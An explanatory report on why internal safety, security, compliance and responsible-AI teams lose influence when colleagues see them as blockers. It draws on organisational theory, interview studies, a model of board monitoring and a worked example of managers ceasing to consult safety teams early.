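# How internal safety functions lose influence when seen as blockers

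## What is an internal safety function, and what gives it power?

An internal safety function is a unit inside an organisation whose job is to find, judge or limit the risks that other units create. Banks have risk managers and compliance officers, software companies have security engineers, drug makers have staff who watch for side effects, universities have laboratory safety officers, and AI developers have teams that test models for dangerous behaviour. People in these units seldom make or sell anything. They work on other people's projects, and most of what they achieve depends on whether those people act on their advice.

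Colleagues sometimes come to see an internal safety function as a blocker, meaning a team that mainly refuses and delays. This reputation may reduce the team's influence. The causation could also run the other way, because a team that nobody consults until the week of a launch can do little except object. Or the reputation may give colleagues a respectable excuse to ignore advice they didn't want anyway. Telling these explanations apart requires some idea of what power a safety function has and where that power comes from.

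### What safety functions can do

Safety functions advise, review other units' work, require changes to it and, in some cases, stop it. Stopping power is the formal right to halt or delay a project, launch or transaction. Organisations differ, but common arrangements look roughly like this:

| Function | What it reviews | What it can usually require | Who can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
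| Computer security | Designs, code, suppliers, access to systems | Fixes before release, where company rules demand its approval | The security chief in an emergency; otherwise senior managers |
| Compliance | Contracts, customers and procedures, against law and policy | New procedures, training, records | The compliance officer where a rule demands consent; otherwise the head of the business |
| Financial risk | Loans, trades and total exposure | Cuts to a position that exceeds a limit | Risk officers or a credit committee, within limits the board sets |
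| Drug safety (pharmacovigilance) | Reports of harm from medicines, above all those on sale | Follow-up of cases; it proposes new warnings or studies | Senior managers or the regulator |
| Laboratory and industrial safety | Experimental protocols, equipment, premises | Protective equipment, training, safe disposal | A licensing committee or site manager; on some sites any worker who sees immediate danger |
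| AI safety | Models' dangerous capabilities and possible misuse | Further tests or safeguards, depending on company policy | Usually the company's leadership |

Any of these teams can advise, but their power to stop an activity varies far more. That power usually applies to a particular event, such as a loan above a set limit or an application for a licence. At the American university that Huising (2015) describes in *To Hive or to Hold?*, a laboratory needed an internal licence before it could work with radioactive or biological material, and the chief safety officer for each material chaired the committee that approved the protocols. Staff with that kind of power can hold up an experiment before it begins, whereas drug safety staff mostly deal with a product that is already on sale and earning money.

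### The three lines model

Many large organisations use the three lines model to describe how they divide the work of managing risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, publishes the standard version.

At a bank that lends to small businesses, for example, the lending department is the first line. It makes the loans and owns the risk, so its managers answer for the losses if borrowers default. The credit risk department is the second line. Its specialists develop controls, monitor the loans and challenge the lenders' judgement. Internal audit is the third line, and checks whether the lenders and the risk specialists are both doing their jobs. The auditors answer to the board, which hires and fires their chief. They stay out of management decisions so that they do not judge their own work.

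Most safety functions belong to the second line, where the IIA places compliance, information security and quality assurance. Their specialists do not own the risk, so the people they challenge normally make the decision. The IIA also describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting line, because their support and challenge form part of management's decisions.

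The lines are roles rather than positions on an organisation chart, so one person can have duties in two of them. *Explained*, the Chartered IIA's guide to the model, notes that blending operating and specialist roles can suit small and medium-sized firms, while financial services regulators require a clear separation.

The scheme grew out of practice. British regulators observed in 2003 that many financial firms already used "three lines of defence", according to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026*, a commentary from a risk-software vendor. The IIA adopted the scheme in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. A critic in GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* had objected that the older version dealt only with defence, though a business succeeds only by taking risks. The IIA's *Statements of Position* page records that a new statement replaced the 2020 paper on 8 July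 2026. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds the core structure unchanged.

The change of name reflects a disagreement about what the specialists are for. One view is that they oversee the operating units by setting policies and checking that people follow them. Protecht prefers to describe them as people who improve management's decisions. A team can do both, but an engineer will probably experience a policy check quite differently from help with a decision.

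AI developers are moving towards a similar structure. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counts four layers of oversight in the accord, including internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by boards. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and have January dates for control standards and board reviews. Much of this adds checking. An auditor may usefully report that a company ignored its safety team, but the audit does not by itself give the team a larger say in the decision.

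### Authority and influence

Formal authority is the right, under an organisation's rules or ranks, to issue instructions or refuse approval. It includes stopping power. Relational authority is the ability to get people to follow instructions voluntarily, which professionals build through their dealings with those people. Huising, drawing on the older sociology of the professions, points out that a command works only if its recipient accepts the other person's claim to give it, and then obeys. That acceptance depends on legitimacy, which is colleagues' belief that a function's role and demands are proper.

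Huising explains why colleagues might ignore a qualified expert by comparing the expert with a doctor or dentist in private practice. Patients choose their dentist, go when something hurts, and expect the advice to help them. If they ignore advice to floss, their teeth get worse and the dentist earns more. Inside an organisation, the researcher did not choose the safety officer, and neither can dismiss the other. The officer's advice may solve a problem for the organisation or the state but slow the researcher down. When the researcher ignores it, the officer looks ineffective, because managers can see that the rules are not working and may step in.

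The biosafety officers at the university Huising studied had formal authority but little relational authority. Researchers complained to managers, and the officers lost control over how they did their own work.

Influence is how far a function's advice changes what the organisation decides, and it doesn't always belong to whoever has formal authority. Medcof (1997), in *Strategic Contingencies and Power in Networks of Internationally Dispersed R&D Facilities*, makes this point about companies with research laboratories abroad, where headquarters may formally take a decision that an expert foreign laboratory has in effect already made. Similarly, a security chief may sign every release form but have little influence if the product managers have already decided on the release by the time the form arrives.

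### The strategic contingencies theory

Some departments have more say than others of the same rank. In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) looked for the reason in the division of labour rather than the personalities of department heads. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson traced the idea to the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who suggested that power goes to those who control areas of uncertainty. Crozier's best-known case was a French tobacco plant where the maintenance engineers had far more power than their rank implied, because machine breakdowns were the main thing that could go wrong and nobody else could repair the machines.

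In this theory, a unit's power depends on three conditions. First, the unit must cope with an uncertainty that matters to others. *Horizontal Power Differences* (O'Byrne and Leavy, 1997) sets out the three ways of doing so: prevent the trouble, forecast it so that others can plan, or absorb it once it arrives, as the maintenance engineers did. Second, the unit must be hard to replace. Third, it must be central, which depends on its pervasiveness (the extent of its links with other units) and its immediacy (how quickly the rest of the organisation would come to a halt if the unit stopped work). A unit that meets all three conditions controls "strategic contingencies", the events on which other units' work depends, so those units have reason to listen to it.

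Hickson's team tested this on small breweries and then on packaging factories, which suited the test because each had the same simple set of departments. The results were clear, but later work is more mixed. *Environment, strategy, and power within top management teams* (1981) reports that executives had more power when they dealt with the main demand of their industry's environment, which is consistent with those results. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version of the theory. Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, traced power to a unit's place in the whole flow of work rather than to the balance of dependence between pairs of units. If that is right, a safety team could do many favours for one product group and still have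 little standing in the company.

O'Byrne and Leavy's own study is small, with four or five interviews at each of three companies, but it shows where the theory can fail. Managers at all three agreed on their company's critical problem, but only one company showed the expected ranking of departments. At an owner-run direct-marketing firm, the chief executive took part in so many decisions that the departments hardly differed in power. In a company run that way, a safety team's standing would presumably depend on the chief executive's opinion of it. O'Byrne and Leavy also cite an earlier researcher who accepted the link between critical work and power but disputed which causes which. Perhaps units that are already powerful acquire the critical work. Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, argued that the theory is open to a long-standing criticism of such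 models, that they neglect how people struggle for power.

### Where safety teams fall short

Hickson and colleagues did not build the theory around safety teams, so applying it to them takes some inference.

Safety teams do cope with uncertainty, but mostly through prevention and forecasting, and successful prevention is hard to see because a breach that was prevented looks like one that was never going to happen. People in the organization also worry about different uncertainties. The board worries about a lawsuit in three years, while the product manager worries about the release date and sees the safety review as another source of uncertainty.

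Safety teams vary in how easily a company can replace them. Few people can judge whether a cluster of liver injuries is due to a drug or to chance. But a company can hire consultants, or turn a specialist's judgement into a checklist that a generalist can use. The cheapest option is to have no safety team, at least where the law doesn't require one.

Safety teams most often fail the condition of centrality, specifically immediacy, which is how soon other work suffers when a team stops. Their links may be wide, since a security team deals with almost every part of a software company. But while a factory stops the same day its maintenance crew stays at home, software whose security reviewers stay at home still ships on time or perhaps early, unless a rule makes their approval compulsory, and any harm turns up months later.

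A compulsory approval changes this, because nothing ships without the team. This centrality is artificial, though, since colleagues depend on the team's signature rather than its help. They can reduce that dependence by seeking an exemption, splitting a project so that each part falls below the threshold for review, or getting somebody more senior to sign. An emergency makes colleagues depend on the team without any rule. During a live attack on a company's network, the security team is handling the problem, few others can do the work, and everybody else is waiting. If the theory holds, the team's power should peak then and fall again as operations return to normal.

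### How to observe influence

The most direct sign of a safety team's influence is a changed decision. An observer can compare the plan before and after the team's advice, but also has to ask whether the plan would have changed anyway. For example, a cost overrun may have led the company to drop a feature that the team objected to.

Access to information is easier to see. Some teams learn about a project from the first planning document, while others learn of it only from the press release. The IIA treats unrestricted access to people, resources and data as essential for internal auditors, but a safety team may have to negotiate for it. Budget is even easier to measure but is probably the weakest of the four signs, because a new law or a scandal can double a team's staff even if no one reads its reports.

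How early colleagues consult the safety team is a better sign of its power than its budget is. A change that might take an afternoon while the design is still on paper could stop the launch if it is requested a week before. A team consulted late therefore has fewer easy changes to offer, however good its advice.

The number of launches a safety team refuses is a misleading measure of its power. Suppose that three companies each launch 60 products a year. At company A, the safety team refuses 12 launches, but senior managers overrule ten of the refusals. At company B, the team refuses none, but it joins each project at the design stage, and engineers alter 20 designs on its advice. Company A's team refuses more launches, but it changes only two decisions, while company B's changes 20. Company C's team also refuses none, because product managers keep the risky projects away from it.

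Companies B and C have identical refusal records but opposite distributions of power. O'Byrne and Leavy explain why in their review of the literature. People exercise power openly when they fight over a decision, and covertly when they prevent an issue from coming up for decision at all. Product managers at company C do the latter to the safety team. A strong safety team can have a comparable effect on product managers, who drop a reckless proposal before writing it down because they know how the review would go. Even a careful comparison of plans before and after the team's advice would miss such proposals. To find them, a researcher would have to ask engineers what they considered but did not propose, and get the list of projects that never reached the team.

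## Why do colleagues come to see safety staff as obstacles?

Suppose a developer plans to release a new feature on Friday, and on Thursday the security team refuses to approve it. The developer complains that security is blocking the release. Perhaps nobody told the security team about the feature until Wednesday. Perhaps the fix would take two weeks, the rule behind the refusal is too vague for anyone to have followed in advance, or the security engineer was condescending. It may also matter that the developer has never seen the security team prevent anything. The developer would make the same complaint in each case, but the remedies are very different, and several are outside the security team's control.

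Researchers have looked for the reasons mainly by interviewing safety staff. Much of this research concerns computer security, compliance, and responsible AI (company work on the fairness, privacy, transparency and harms of AI products). The best-supported explanation is that safety work takes time from people whose managers reward them for something else.

### Do colleagues really think so?

For *CISOs and Organisational Culture*, Ashenden and Sasse (2013) interviewed five chief information security officers (CISOs) in oil, banking, insurance, media and government, all at organisations that followed recognised good practice. All five believed that security was a "tough sell" and that employees saw it as an impediment to their jobs. Ashenden and Sasse could not work out where this belief had come from. The CISOs mostly sent messages to employees and had little idea how employees received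 them. Only one described asking employees anything directly, and that survey revealed a different problem. Staff were extremely confident that the company network protected them, but the IT department said it was very insecure.

Some of safety staff's reputation as obstacles may exist mainly in their own minds. Ashenden and Sasse argue that CISOs' messages failed to catch on partly because the CISOs did not expect the business to take them seriously. They base this on a close reading of the words five CISOs used in interviews. That method can suggest an explanation but can't show how common it is, especially with so few people.

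Da Silva and Jensen (2022), in *Cyber security is a dark art*, interviewed 15 chief information security officers (CISOs) and six senior leaders at 18 listed companies, mostly multinationals based in Britain. One CISO worried about seeming unreasonable, bureaucratic and uncommercial, and another felt like an outside body that the business had to negotiate with. The leaders' remarks suggest that these worries had some basis. One chief executive called security teams "by nature quite expensive to run", and a finance chief implied that bad news was unwelcome. But the leaders also trusted their CISOs' expertise, and several found the prospect of an attack frightening, so they evidently thought the job necessary. They may have been somewhat polite about the role, since the interviewer was a practising CISO.

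### The cost to other people

For *Employees Who Don't Accept the Time Security Takes Are Not Aware Enough* (2023), Hielscher, Menges and colleagues held five half-day workshops over eight months with 30 members of a Swiss community of CISOs. They asked how much time employees spent each day on security tasks such as logging in, and the guesses ranged from zero to 15 minutes. Most of the CISOs admitted they had never thought about how disruptive logging in could be, and some disliked the question. One replied that an employee who doesn't accept the time is "not aware enough" and needs more awareness training, which would take more of the employee's time.

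The median organisation in the group had 4,500 employees, so 15 minutes a day from each comes to 1,125 hours, or the full working day of about 140 people. A CISO who asked for 140 extra staff would have to defend the request at length, but nobody has to defend the same amount of work when it is spread over everybody else, because it appears in no budget. Hielscher and colleagues cite an earlier argument by the security researcher Cormac Herley that people who give security advice treat users' time as free, and that following much of the advice on passwords and scam emails isn't worth the time it takes.

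Studies of employees support the idea that security rules disrupt their work. According to Hielscher and colleagues' summary, employees who broke security rules were occasionally unaware of the risk, but almost always the rule had got in the way of their main work. In one study, employees described logging in as a "wall of disruption" and had begun rearranging their work to log in less often. In another, password rules required employees to remember more than they could. This is the strongest evidence on the question because the affected employees provided it, but it comes from a fairly small circle of researchers. Angela Sasse co-wrote the password study, the five-interview study and the Swiss study.

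The Swiss CISOs knew that the business came first. One said employees are paid for "numbers and not the security". Yet few concluded that security should therefore take less effort, and none described a measure that would make employees' security tasks easier. When software developers wanted the administrator rights they needed to install their tools, one CISO said this "must be forbidden!"

Part of the explanation is that the CISOs had little power themselves. They could not make managers release staff for training, so they offered voluntary events that people attended if they had time. One CISO recalled working hard to find five colleagues to help with an awareness programme. Two soon dropped out, and eventually only one remained. An employee who skips the training looks careless, even though nobody reduced their other work to make time for it.

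Hielscher and colleagues recommend that the CISO and the rest of the organisation agree on an amount of employee time for security, to be set aside alongside other duties. They do not recommend giving the CISO more authority to demand that time. Under such an agreement, the CISO would have to state how much time security needs, which would discourage asking for more and give colleagues a specific figure to dispute.

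The workshops are limited evidence. The researchers took notes instead of recording the sessions, one of them argued with the participants, and every participant had volunteered for a series on fitting security to the people who use it. Of the 92 people invited, 53 never answered. CISOs with no interest in employees' time presumably did not take part, so the problem may be somewhat worse than it appeared in the workshops.

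### Late arrival

The most frequent complaint in responsible AI is that companies give the work lower priority than other AI development. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work in the industry, and more than 120 of them report this problem. Because the figure counts papers that mention the problem, it is better evidence of how widespread the complaint is than of how much harm the neglect does. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

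Responsible AI work starts late when it has low priority. Product and model teams set the schedule and budget, and responsible AI staff fit their tests into the remaining time, which is often enough only for a superficial bias check. If they ask for more time, leaders push back because the work would cost money or delay the launch. Start-ups may have no capacity for the work at all because they are trying to survive.

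For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Power in these companies centred on product launches, so concerns that might have stalled a launch were liable to go unaddressed. Frequent reorganisations made this worse by breaking up the relationships ethics staff relied on to get information and do their work. A specialist might spend months getting to know a product team well enough to hear about its plans early, only for the company to split the team up.

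*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019, when many companies were just starting this work. Most organisations acted only under outside pressure, above all from disastrous press coverage. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models already moving towards deployment. Colleagues in those companies first encountered responsible AI when the volunteers raised problems with nearly finished products.

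Security chiefs describe something similar. The Swiss CISOs said that money usually arrives after a major incident. One CISO whom Da Silva and Jensen interviewed described the job as "turning over rocks", which makes things appear to get worse. Another attended board meetings only when something had gone wrong. Directors who meet the CISO only at such times will probably not look forward to the next meeting, however well the CISO does the job.

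Safety staff may come to be seen as obstacles because they join projects late, or they may join late because product managers already expect a refusal and keep quiet about their projects. These interviews can't distinguish between these explanations, since they mostly record what people said at one time and did not follow projects from the first plan to the launch.

There are signs of improvement. Deng and colleagues reviewed papers published up to August 2025 and found that, in studies from 2024 and 2025, many AI teams looked for possible bias in training data while they were still defining the problem. In earlier studies, teams often neglected fairness at that stage or reacted only after outsiders had reported a fault.

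### Unclear rules and unclear jobs

An unclear rule causes colleagues more trouble than a strict but clear one, because they can't plan for it. In more than 100 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, researchers complain that the guidelines, policies and tools for responsible AI are too abstract for daily work. An engineer who is told that a model must be fair, but not which measure of fairness applies or what score is good enough, can't know when the job is done. Some practitioners coped by running every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what they meant.

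More than 120 papers in the review report that people with responsible AI duties lack some of the expertise they need. Staff with a background in law, ethics or design struggle to turn a principle into an instruction for engineers, and engineers struggle to explain test results to managers. Colleagues who receive vague advice may reasonably conclude that the adviser is delaying them for no good reason. This explanation is uncomfortable for safety staff and easy to leave out when they describe their own difficulties, so it is notable that so many studies mention it.

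Some of the vagueness is unavoidable. Da Silva and Jensen found that senior leaders wanted security risks in measurable form, while CISOs felt frustrated because often "there isn't a clear answer". One CISO said that without data, the decision rested on experience and gut feeling. The CISO may well be right to rely on experience, but a manager whose project has to wait will find it hard to tell an expert's gut feeling from a whim.

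The jobs can be as unclear as the rules. Of the 26 people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 14 worked on responsible AI without a team, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. When one interviewee raised possible unfairness in an algorithm, the response was "Whose job is this?" Volunteers had trouble explaining the work in their performance reviews, and some put their careers at risk by doing it. Ali and colleagues likewise found that ethics staff took considerable personal risks when they spoke up about possible harm, especially if they came from marginalised groups. When a company has not given anyone the duty to object, an objection looks like one person's opinion, and colleagues see that person as difficult. With a clear mandate, they could treat the objection as part of a procedure.

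Even a formal job may not be enough to win colleagues' acceptance. In *Legitimating the legitimate* (2014), Treviño, den Nieuwenboer and colleagues studied ethics and compliance officers, whose task is to see that employees behave lawfully and ethically. Most of the officers owed their jobs to outside challenges to the organisation's legitimacy, such as those that follow a scandal. Inside the organisation, the officers then found their own legitimacy in doubt. This is probably because a company can satisfy a regulator by creating the post, but the post solves no problem for the sales manager, who never asked for it. The laboratory safety officers in Huising's university were in a similar situation, since their advice could help the institution while slowing down the researcher.

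Some managers see no problem for safety staff to solve. In *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2017), den Nieuwenboer described a common assumption among business leaders that they "don't hire crooks" and so need not worry about misconduct. To leaders who assume this, a compliance officer looks like an unnecessary expense. Responsible AI staff have met the same attitude. Deng and colleagues report that in studies from 2019 to 2022, some developers believed their work raised no responsible AI issues.

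Ashenden and Sasse go further and suggest that senior managers may have an interest in keeping the safety function at a distance. Once a company has a security department, its leaders have met the legal requirement and passed much of the responsibility to specialists. If everyone still regards security as a technical matter handled elsewhere in the organisation, a manager who bypasses it can justify doing so by citing the importance of the business. In that case, security's reputation as an obstacle is an excuse, and better conduct by the security team would not remove it. Ashenden and Sasse base this on what CISOs told them, and CISOs have an obvious reason to find it convincing. One CISO put much of the blame lower down, on what he called the "treacle of middle management", where security competes with all the other goals managers have to meet.

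### Manner

Safety staff sometimes give colleagues reason to dislike them. One of the five chief information security officers (CISOs) in a study by Ashenden and Sasse described his efforts to influence employees as "preaching". Another used pizza and video games to attract financial traders to security briefings. All five spoke of employees both as partners whose cooperation they needed and as something like children who needed protection and rules. Ashenden and Sasse think this leaves employees unsure what the CISO expects of them. Treating employees as partners implies that they share responsibility for mistakes, which would be unfair to expect of children.

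The Swiss workshops produced blunter examples. Although the researchers opened the series by arguing against blaming users, CISOs still called employees the "weakest link" in every later workshop. At least four spoke similarly of their own superiors, whom they wanted to educate or make more self-critical. In Britain, one CISO said that explaining risks to senior colleagues was like talking to children. Another ran simulated attacks for the executive committee and described with some relish how frightened its members became.

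Fear may get colleagues to listen to a CISO, but it also makes the CISO unwelcome. *Growth Through Ethical Role Identity Work*, by den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues, describes how compliance officers impose ethical expectations that their coworkers find threatening, and how the officers feel threatened in return. Each side's defensiveness then presumably confirms the other's suspicions.

Many safety staff know that colleagues may see them as obstacles, and they try to avoid it. In the interviews by Da Silva and Jensen, 13 of the 15 CISOs presented themselves as pragmatic, which suggests they expected people to assume the opposite. One was proud of having changed security from something "done to" colleagues into something done with them. Some of the Swiss CISOs wanted to approach employees by offering help, and one said that employees appreciated individual conversations. Others replied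 that this was impossible in a large organisation. A CISO with 14,000 employees can't talk to each of them individually, so most will know the security team only through its emails and refusals.

There is little evidence that manner is the main cause, though it is the one cause that safety staff can change by themselves. Neither the workshops nor the interviews compared tactful teams with tactless ones. Hielscher and colleagues also attribute much of the CISOs' attitude to overwork and to feeling unappreciated by both employees and managers, and they think it wrong to blame people who lack the power to change their situation. If they are right, a harsh manner is at least partly a result of having little influence.

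### Success that nobody sees

Because successful prevention is hard to see, safety staff look for other ways to justify their work, and some of these make their reputation worse.

The 40 compliance officers in the 2014 study had tried several ways to improve colleagues' opinions of them. Some avoided the word "ethics" and talked about integrity or business principles. Others reported how many employees they had trained or how many calls the ethics hotline had received. Den Nieuwenboer pointed out to Diepenbrock that a rise in calls could mean that employees trust the hotline or that more of them are misbehaving. The interviews are better evidence of what the officers tried than of whether it worked.

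The CISOs in Ashenden and Sasse's study had the same trouble. They used marketing language and counted visits to the security website, but recognised that the counts did not show whether anyone had changed their behaviour.

The Swiss CISOs relied on phishing simulations, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails and counts how many people click. During the workshops, a researcher presented evidence that these exercises had not been shown to make employees better at spotting real scams. The CISOs defended the exercises anyway because they produced figures. One said that asking superiors for more time didn't work, but "if I show the phishing simulation numbers, then it works". Some reported that the exercises had damaged relations with employees. At one company, staff were "super confused" after being trained, sent a fake scam email and then blamed for clicking on it.

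So a security chief who has to prove success to the board may do it in ways that annoy everyone else. The board likes to see a falling click rate, but employees see a security department that sets traps. A less visible measure, such as better filtering of scam emails, might protect the company more and bother employees less, but it would give the security chief less to show the board.

This problem may be harder to solve at AI companies, because their staff rely on metrics and expect others to do the same. Ali and colleagues found that companies rewarded employees on metrics tied to financial gain from frequent new products, while the results of ethics work were difficult to quantify. Most of the people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed said that they lacked measures that captured the effect of their work, and some thought misleading measures were more dangerous than none. When a review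 delays a launch by two weeks, colleagues can easily calculate what the delay cost, but not how much harm the review prevented.

Deng and colleagues cite several recent studies in which companies made good documentation of how a model performs part of employees' performance targets, which kept employees doing this tedious work. Practitioners in other studies worried that such documentation would become a box-ticking exercise. If it does, colleagues will have another reason to resent whoever asks them for it.

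### The people on the receiving end

Nearly all of this evidence comes from safety staff talking about themselves. The six interview and workshop studies with known numbers of participants had 147 in total, and only ten took part to give another side's view. Six were the senior leaders whom Da Silva and Jensen interviewed, who rank above the CISO and are not the people who struggle with passwords. The other four were machine-learning specialists in Ali and colleagues' study. Many others whom Ali's team approached refused to talk, often because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

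Safety staff have reasons to slant their accounts, since it is more comfortable to say that colleagues dislike the function than that they find its advice poor. People who agree to an interview about obstacles may also have met more of them than most. For security, research on employees and passwords partly fills this gap in the evidence. It supports the complaint about time and effort much more directly than any complaint about personality.

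Accounts from responsible AI staff suggest that their colleagues don't generally resent them as blockers. Ali and colleagues report that ethics workers found product teams largely "agreeable". Kate, a doctoral student who had held AI ethics roles at several companies, said that people were happy to help and wanted to take part. Goodwill may even have grown. Deng and colleagues cite a researcher who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 and found that they had noticed a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Yet studies from 2024 and 2025 still report that companies give the work too little time and too few staff, and in some studies practitioners said that many colleagues choose other projects because those come with more resources. It seems that people can like the safety team and approve of its aims but still give its work the lowest priority.

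## How does being seen as an obstacle reduce a team's influence?

Even a well-liked safety team can be given the lowest priority, so a reputation as a blocker is not the only cause of weakness and may not be the main one. But it could make a weak team weaker. The usual explanation is a loop in which colleagues who expect a refusal act in ways that make one more likely.

### The loop, step by step

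Suppose a security team delayed a product manager's last project by a month. The manager's next project will send customers' locations to an advertising partner, and the manager expects more trouble.

1. The manager contacts the security team later than last time and tells it less. The request mentions "a partner integration" and leaves out the locations.
2. The team sees the project a week before launch. At the planning stage it could have suggested sending only the customer's city. By now the company has signed the contract and the engineers have finished the code, so the team can only approve the project or refuse it.
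3. The team refuses more often, although its standards are the same as before.
4. Its objections get worse. With three days and a thin description, the reviewers demand protections that the engineers have already built, and miss a flaw that the design documents would have shown them.
5. Managers notice the mistakes and take the next objection less seriously. A senior manager overrules one, nothing bad happens for months, and the next overruling is easier.
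6. Word gets around, and other managers put off contacting the team too.

The team loses influence at step 2, where it has fewer changes left to propose, and at step 5, where people discount the changes it does propose. This can happen even when everyone is reasonable, since the manager is right to expect a refusal and the team may well be right to refuse a project it has barely seen. The loop can also run the other way, with early contact leading to easy fixes, fewer refusals and more early contact.

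Practitioners recognise this cycle. *What Smart Business Leaders Do When Cybersecurity Blocks Progress*, an article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, describes leaders who put off talking to the security chief because they expect friction. By the time they do talk, the chief's "only viable move is to say no". The article is opinion and offers no data. The interview studies support individual steps in the cycle, especially that teams are consulted late, but not the cycle as a whole.

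### Why a manager might tell a strict monitor less

The economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira worked out the logic of step 1 for company boards in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). The paper starts from the fact that a board both advises and monitors the chief executive.

In the model, the chief executive and the shareholders disagree somewhat about which projects are best, and the chief executive values being the one who decides. The chief executive also knows things about the company that the board does not. Sharing that knowledge improves the board's advice, which the chief executive welcomes. But it also leads the board to monitor more actively, because a board that understands a project has more reason to step in and change it. Boards that are more independent of management monitor harder.

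Stripped down, the chief executive shares the information only if

A > p × C

where A is the value of better advice to the chief executive, C is the value of keeping control of the decision, and p is the extra chance of losing control once the board knows more. A stricter board means a higher p, and beyond some level of strictness the chief executive keeps quiet. The board then advises badly, and it also monitors badly, since it does not know what to look for. Shareholders can therefore do better with a board that is somewhat friendly to management than with the strictest one available.

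Some differences between a safety team and a board make the problem worse. The board's advice is useful to the chief executive, but a safety team's advice, like that of Huising's laboratory officers, may only slow down the person who receives it. If the advice has little or even negative value to the manager, the manager has no reason to confide in the team, and becoming friendlier would not help much unless the team also offered something managers wanted. A safety team also deals with dozens of managers who talk to one another, so a strict decision on one project can silence people on ten others.

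A safety team is also less frightening than a board, because it can't dismiss the manager and the manager can often appeal to someone more senior. It may have its own sources of information, too. A security team that can read the code, or a drug safety team that receives reports directly from doctors, depends less on what managers choose to tell it.

Friendliness also has a drawback in the model, because a lenient board lets through projects that shareholders would have wanted it to stop. Similarly, a safety team that learned about every risk but never acted on any would be useless. Adams and Ferreira also considered two-board systems, which separate supervision from advice. A company could try something similar by letting engineers consult security advisers who take no part in approvals, though this works only if the engineers believe the advisers won't pass on what they hear.

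### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, early advice from a safety team saves a product manager 3 weeks of rework, and a block sets the manager back 10 weeks. A manager who keeps quiet hopes to launch without meeting the team, and so expects neither gain nor loss. If the manager thinks the chance of a block is p, consulting early saves an expected 3 − 10p weeks, which is positive only if p is below 30%.

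Keeping quiet doesn't always work. The team hears about some of the quiet projects anyway, shortly before launch, and blocks 50% of them. It blocks only 10% of the projects that arrive early. Managers don't know these two figures, because all they see is the team's overall record. If a share e of the reviewed projects arrive early, the overall block rate is

0.1e + 0.5(1 − e) = 0.5 − 0.4e

which comes to exactly 30% when half of the projects arrive early.

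| Projects arriving early, out of 100 reviewed | Early projects blocked | Late projects blocked | Overall block rate | What managers do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 10 | 18% | More consult early |
| 60 | 6 | 20 | 26% | More consult early |
| 50 | 5 | 25 | 30% | No change |
| 40 | 4 | 30 | 34% | Fewer consult early |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 42% | Fewer consult early |

If a team starts with 60 early projects, that number drifts towards 100 and the team's block rate falls to 10%. If it starts with 40, the number drifts towards zero and the block rate rises to 50%. Two such teams could have the same staff and standards, but anyone who compared them at the end would probably conclude that one was helpful and the other obstructive.

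A short period of strictness can cause a team to keep losing influence after the period ends. Suppose 55 of 100 projects arrive early, and the team blocks 28% of all projects. After an embarrassing breach, it blocks 20% of early projects for a few months, which raises the overall rate to 33.5%. Some managers stop consulting the team, and the number of early projects drops to 45. The team then returns to its old standards, but because more projects now arrive late, it still blocks 32% overall, and more managers stop consulting it.

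The collapse happens because managers misunderstand how likely an early project is to be blocked. The chance is 10%, so consulting early is worth 2 weeks on average even when the team's reputation is at its worst. The team could correct the misunderstanding by publishing separate block rates for early and late projects. This would help less if the managers who come early mostly have safe projects, because the 10% rate would then understate the risk for a manager with a risky one.

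Real managers also differ in how much a delay hurts them, and some would consult early whatever the team's record. A real team would therefore probably not have a tipping point at exactly one half, and might well settle somewhere in the middle.

### Compulsory review

The collapse in the example depends on managers believing that they can avoid the team. A company can prevent this by requiring every project to go through review. As far as managers can tell from the overall record, waiting then doesn't change the chance of a block, and consulting early still saves 3 weeks, so it is the better choice at any block rate.

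The company can prevent the collapse without catching everyone. If managers expect the team to find 40% of the quiet projects, keeping quiet also becomes risky, and the break-even block rate rises from 30% to 50%. The overall rate in the example never goes above 50%, so the collapse would not start.

Compulsory review ensures that managers consult the safety team, but they still decide what to write in the request. A manager who describes a risk fully may get useful advice but may also be blocked, while one who leaves it out expects the review to go smoothly. The prospect of a block can therefore discourage managers from being candid, just as it can discourage them from consulting the team early when review is voluntary. Compulsory review may even hide the problem, because the company's records will show that the safety team saw every project at the design stage.

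The power to demand a form does not automatically make managers candid. For that, the team also needs a way to discover what managers have left out, such as running its own tests, and managers need to expect a worse outcome from concealing a problem than from reporting it.

### Prevention that earns no credit

Concealment is common even where no safety team is involved. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen detailed case studies of process improvement in industries including cars, oil, chemicals and semiconductors. Process improvement means the maintenance, training and redesign that make later work go better. In every organisation studied, engineers routinely hid serious design problems because they feared what managers would do to them. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the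 "liars' club", where everyone overstated their progress and hoped somebody else's defects would come out first.

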